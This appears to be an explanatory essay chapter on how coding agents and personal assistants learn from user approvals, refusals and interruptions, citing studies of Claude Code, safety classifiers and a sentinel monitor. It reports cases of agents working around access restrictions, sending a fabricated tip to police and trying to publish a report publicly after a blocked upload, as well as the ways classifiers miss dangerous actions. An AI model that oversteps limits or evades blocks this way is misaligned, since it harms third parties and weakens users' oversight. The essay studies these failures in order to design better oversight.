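Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as maths, programming and logic puzzles. Song and colleagues also tested story writing, with a language model scoring the stories from 1 to 10. Stories averaged 8.8 after training with criticism and 6.8 after training with GRPO. But they replaced criticisms with bare verdicts only in puzzles and maths. The language model's scores may also not match any particular reader's taste.

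Refusals may work less well for personal preferences than for maths. A maths model has been trained on a great deal of correct maths, so when a wrong step becomes less likely, the alternatives that become more likely are often right. When Ana refuses the 6:10 flight, the same mechanism moves her assistant toward whatever it predicts travellers in general would like. If her taste is unusual, each refusal barely raises the probability of her favourite flight, as with the token 9 in the apple example. Her sentence about the school run could correct this at once, as long as the assistant applies it only to her own trips on school days.

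## AI agents in use: what approvals, refusals and interruptions teach

People who use an agent for their own work rarely have correct answers to check its output against, so the agent can learn what they want only from what they tell it and how they react to what it does. The fullest records of those reactions come from coding agents, which edit a software project's files and run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is one of the most widely used. In its manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it changes a file or runs a command. It can also ask the user to approve a plan for the whole task.

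### Commands and plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The entropy formula turns these rates into the most that one answer can teach:

| Request | Refused | Most one answer can teach | Answers needed for 10 bits, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | 3% | 0.19 bits | 51 |
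| Plan | 39% | 0.96 bits | 10 |

A plan takes longer to read than a command, so a careful reviewer might teach the agent as much per minute by reviewing commands as by reviewing plans.

The refusal rates probably differ partly because the requests are about different things. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to sort the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts are usually about execution decisions, which users mostly leave to the agent anyway. Ana, for example, might have firm views on a draft itinerary but not care which web form her assistant fills in first.

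Many users also turn off approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts disabled. A narrow rule can teach an agent more than a single approval because it also covers cases that haven't come up yet, but a rule that allows everything shows only that the user doesn't want to be asked.

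The approval rate may also be rising. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93%, at which each answer can convey at most 0.37 bits. If the two approval rates measure the same thing, that maximum has since fallen by about half.

None of this proves that people approve commands carelessly, since most commands are probably harmless. Testing whether users read the approval prompts requires planting a command they should refuse.

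### A planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran an automated classifier, a language model that checks actions in place of the user, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

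People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

We can use the noisy-channel formula to estimate how much a tester's answer reveals about whether a command is dangerous. We assume that half of all commands are dangerous, which is far from true in practice but close to the mix at which such answers carry the most information, and that testers refuse 3% of safe commands, since ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts overall. For the classifier, we set this rate at 0.4%, the share of harmless actions that an earlier version blocked in real use at Anthropic.

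| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | Information about danger per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 3% | 0.03 bits |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.04 bits |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.002 bits |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.4% | 0.72 bits |

The answers in the first row have an entropy of 0.41 bits, more than nine tenths of which is noise. After 50 prompts, the testers refuse dangerous commands almost as rarely as we assume they refuse safe ones, so an agent could learn almost nothing from their answers about which commands are dangerous.

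If one command in a thousand is dangerous, an answer from the average tester carries about 0.00015 bits of information about danger. An agent would need about 6,600 answers to collect one bit, and fewer than one refusal in 200 would involve a dangerous command. The other refusals aren't necessarily mistakes, since a user may refuse a safe command because she prefers another tool, and the agent can learn that preference. The ceiling of 0.19 bits includes everything a refusal could mean, while the 0.00015 bits include only information about danger.

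The experiment warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone who did. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the classifier is arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

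The classifier became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps. An agent that works this way gets fewer approvals and refusals from its user. The classifier's refusals can't replace hers as evidence about her taste, because they follow general rules, such as those about deleting data or sending it outside the company. She can add her own rules, but then she is explaining what she wants in words.

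### Why people interrupt

Users who no longer approve each action can still interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often they do, counting in turns. A turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

People who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. With practice, people seem to shift from approving the agent's actions in advance to interrupting it when something goes wrong. An agent can learn at most 0.44 bits from whether an experienced user interrupts a turn, up from 0.29 bits for a newer user, but only if the user is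 watching.

Anthropic then had its model Claude read 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why the user interrupted | Share | What the agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | What was wrong or what it didn't know |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To work faster or do less |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | That its help was sufficient |
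| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | Which steps to leave to the user |
| To change the requirements | 5% | That the goal has changed |

In nearly a third of interruptions, therefore, the user stops the agent to correct it or explain something. An agent that recorded the stop but not the message would lose most of what the user was trying to teach it.

The agent could also draw false conclusions from an interruption. In 14% of cases the user was ready to take over, but an algorithm such as RLIF would still penalise the agent's last action. If Ana halts a booking because she has reached the airline's desk and can buy the ticket there, her assistant shouldn't infer that she disliked the flight. A stop button doesn't transmit the reason for an interruption. Knowing it would give the agent up to 2.2 bits of information, if we count all the less common reasons as one more category.

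Developers gave similar reasons for intervening in the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), where 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). All three concern the task as a whole, so a permission prompt about a single command gives the user little opportunity to raise them. An agent also couldn't tell from a refusal which one the user had in mind.

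In an independent dataset, people objected in words about ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they pushed back in their next message, often by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. A language model classified these messages, and people who volunteer their logs may not be typical, but classification errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

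An agent that received only vetoes would miss nearly all of this information. Some of the messages were plain rejections, but an agent told that "the login page still crashes" also learns where to look.

### What agents ask about

Agents also stop by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic grouped the reasons for 500,000 of these pauses and other completed turns:

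| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

When the agents stopped, they asked for a yes or no, as in a permission prompt, only about one time in nine. More than a third of the time they asked for a comparison, and at other times they asked for an explanation. Similarly, the human learners in Cakmak and Thomaz's study seldom asked whether an action was right when they could ask about something else.

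Baumann and colleagues report that coding agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. This doesn't have to contradict Anthropic's finding, because an agent can ask more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely. The studies also cover different users. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Interruptions become less frequent as agents improve, at least among Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent therefore had fewer interventions to learn from in each session, as expected from the counting arguments.

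### Refusals as obstacles

A refusal blocks one action but leaves the task unfinished. Suppose Ana's assistant tries to pay for a flight with her work card and she presses "deny". She may want it to use her private card or to wait before buying the ticket, and her refusal doesn't show which. An assistant designed only to finish the booking will try the private card, while one designed to follow her preferences has a reason to ask first, because she may have meant to prevent the purchase itself.

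Agents in use sometimes behave like the first assistant. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic sorted its models' unintended actions into four groups, two of which were workarounds. In one, Claude got past a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In the other, it got around the limits of a tool it used to read web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

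These restrictions were technical barriers rather than human interventions, but an agent that hits a barrier learns only that its attempt failed, as it would from a bare refusal. Whether it should fix the attempt or give up the aim depends on why the barrier is there. For example, it should retry a download that failed because of a bad connection, but not one that failed because the user hasn't paid.

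Another case in the report shows how a list of prohibitions can leave a gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a model that was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't cover ordinary forms. The model found a police form for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. The police system marked it as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

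Such a list works like a set of vetoes given in advance. The designers ruled out several kinds of action, and the agent chose from the rest. A sentence stating the list's purpose, such as "do nothing that a stranger would have to deal with", would have covered police forms without naming them, although the agent would still have had to apply it correctly.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it therefore sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task, without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, a person has to decide. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

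The stated reason also makes mistaken refusals less harmful, because the agent can usually find another way to continue. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 1,000 harmless actions would contain about four mistaken blocks. If the errors were independent, an agent would reach twenty mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. A classifier that misclassifies a certain kind of action could wrongly block three in a row much sooner, but then the user would at least find out.

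### How far one approval reaches

Agents and classifiers can also treat an approval as covering more than the user meant. In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent.

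When Ana approves a €175 flight, her assistant can conclude that she prefers this flight to no booking, but not that she would approve a €175 hotel room or the same flight next week. A cautious agent would treat each approval as covering only that one action, but then it has to keep asking. Anthropic tried to solve the problem by rewording a classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

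The 52 test cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the agent's action or someone flagged it afterwards. Here the developers, rather than the agent, were learning from vetoes. They collected only 52 because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous and someone to notice it.

### A sentinel that gives reasons

A person who waits for visible trouble may stop an agent too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half of the runs contained their decisive mistake by step 7 and were beyond repair by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

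Their alternative is a sentinel, a small language model that reads each action before the agent carries it out. It can let the action through, hold it back and advise the agent what to change, or pause the run and ask a person for missing information or permission. The sentinel decides when to ask, whereas in the Oversight Game the agent itself learned when to do so.

The researchers collected about 6,900 decision points from recorded runs, a third of them from SWE-chat. They trained the sentinel on 5,680 of these and kept the rest for testing. A language model labelled each point by whether an intervention would probably have helped the agent finish the task, and human auditors rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed. The researchers used questions that agents had asked real users as examples of when to pause.

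Zhao and colleagues gave a larger teacher model the outcome of each action and had it judge whether someone should have stepped in. They then trained the sentinel to make the same judgements from what was known before the action, using the teacher's judgement only where access to the outcome had made it more accurate.

They tested the sentinel with three coding agents on 50 ordinary programming tasks and on 100 tasks from which important details were missing. The table shows the share each agent solved:

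| Coding agent | Ordinary tasks, alone | Ordinary tasks, with sentinel | Missing details, alone | Missing details, with sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

The strongest agent improved the least. It succeeded on three more of the 50 ordinary tasks, and the system processed nearly 60% more text to do so.

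In the ordinary tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the sentinel intervened 242 times. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The sentinel turned eight failed tasks into successes and one success into a failure. Another method intervened 284 times, but only three of its interventions helped. It turned one failure into a success and six successes into failures, so the agent completed more tasks without it.

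The teacher's hindsight mattered a great deal. When the teacher couldn't see the outcome, the agent solved only 36% of the ordinary tasks, close to the 34% it solved without a teacher. In both cases, the sentinel raised fewer false alarms than the full version but missed more of the actions that needed attention. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent can sometimes recognise a harmless false alarm and carry on, whereas nothing stops an action the sentinel misses.

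This differs from the noisy channel, where mistaken vetoes did more damage than missed ones. That calculation measured what an agent could learn from bare refusals when bad proposals were rare. The sentinel is meant to get the current task done, and its advice lets the agent judge whether the objection makes sense. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the advice and how much from holding back the action.

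The pauses matter most for a person with little time. On decisions it hadn't seen before, the sentinel scored 93 out of 100 for recognising when to pause and ask a person, and 66 for recognising when to give advice. Both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. But the sentinel had learned what helps an agent finish a programming task, and it would need different examples to learn when Ana wants a say in her travel plans. The coding agent wasn't trained on the advice, so it would need the same advice again in the next session.

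### Predicting the answer

A system can also save the user's attention by predicting her decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide which personal data an agent may use. Participants' decisions were fairly consistent within one area of life and carried over to others, and some groups of people made similar decisions. The researchers therefore tried to predict each person's decisions from her own past ones and those of similar users.

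The system can use other people's decisions as a prior for what someone wants. This can spare that person many questions, but the prior is misleading when their tastes are unusual, as with Ana's window seat.

Permission requests also often form a hierarchy, which makes each answer more informative. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) use this hierarchy in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*. For instance, access to Ana's calendar includes access to her work and family appointments. If she refuses access to the calendar, the assistant can rule out both kinds, and if she approves access to the family appointments, it can infer that she doesn't object to every use of the calendar.

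Cui and colleagues' model bases its prediction for each part on its prediction for the whole. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that Ana would allow some access to her calendar, and a 50% chance that she would then include the family appointments. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance for the family appointments. Calculated this way, the chance for a part can never exceed the chance for the whole. Cui and colleagues report that the model predicted well on simulated data, AI-generated user profiles and real decisions, and that it never allowed a part while refusing the whole.

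To estimate what such a model might save, suppose a user would refuse 30 of 1,000 requests, the same 3% as in Claude Code. Suppose also that the model can pick out 100 requests that each have a 25.5% chance of refusal, and that the other 900 each have a 0.5% chance.

| Requests | Most one answer can teach | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uncertain ones | 0.82 bits | 82 bits |
| 900 predictable ones | 0.05 bits | 41 bits |

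If the system asks only about the uncertain requests, it can still collect up to two thirds of the information with a tenth of the questions. The user may also read 100 prompts more carefully than 1,000, given how quickly the testers' attention declined.

But the system would also approve four or five requests that she would have refused, and it wouldn't find out. Her preferences may also change, and the predictions would then get worse without producing any new refusals. As in the apple-tasting problem, the remedy is to ask about some of the requests that seem predictable. Asking about one in fifty would add 18 questions.

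A user could also choose to review only the actions that can't be undone. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so she would review about one action in 125. She would catch irreversible mistakes, but her decisions on those actions wouldn't necessarily be the ones that teach the agent most about her.

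### Training on accepted suggestions

Code editors such as Cursor collect approvals and refusals without showing a prompt. They suggest the next few lines while a programmer types, and she either presses a key to accept the suggestion or ignores it and keeps typing.

A developer can use these reactions as rewards. Say an accepted suggestion earns 1 point, an ignored one loses half a point, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion is worth

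p − 0.5 × (1 − p)

points on average, which is positive only if p is above one third. The model can therefore learn when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest. If the developer removed the point for acceptance and kept the penalty, the best policy would be to suggest nothing, much as the lander avoided stops by staying in the air.

These reactions can be far more informative than answers to permission prompts. If a programmer accepts one suggestion in three, each reaction carries up to 0.92 bits. When she ignores a suggestion, the lines she types instead also demonstrate what she wanted, with no extra effort because she was going to write them anyway.

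An accepted suggestion can still turn out to be bad. Baumann and colleagues tracked the code that agents wrote until users saved a version of their project, and only 59% of it was still there. A developer could reward the model for code that survives, which takes longer but accounts for users who change their minds. Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code, users kept 65% of what it produced, and Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better or users may have checked it less.
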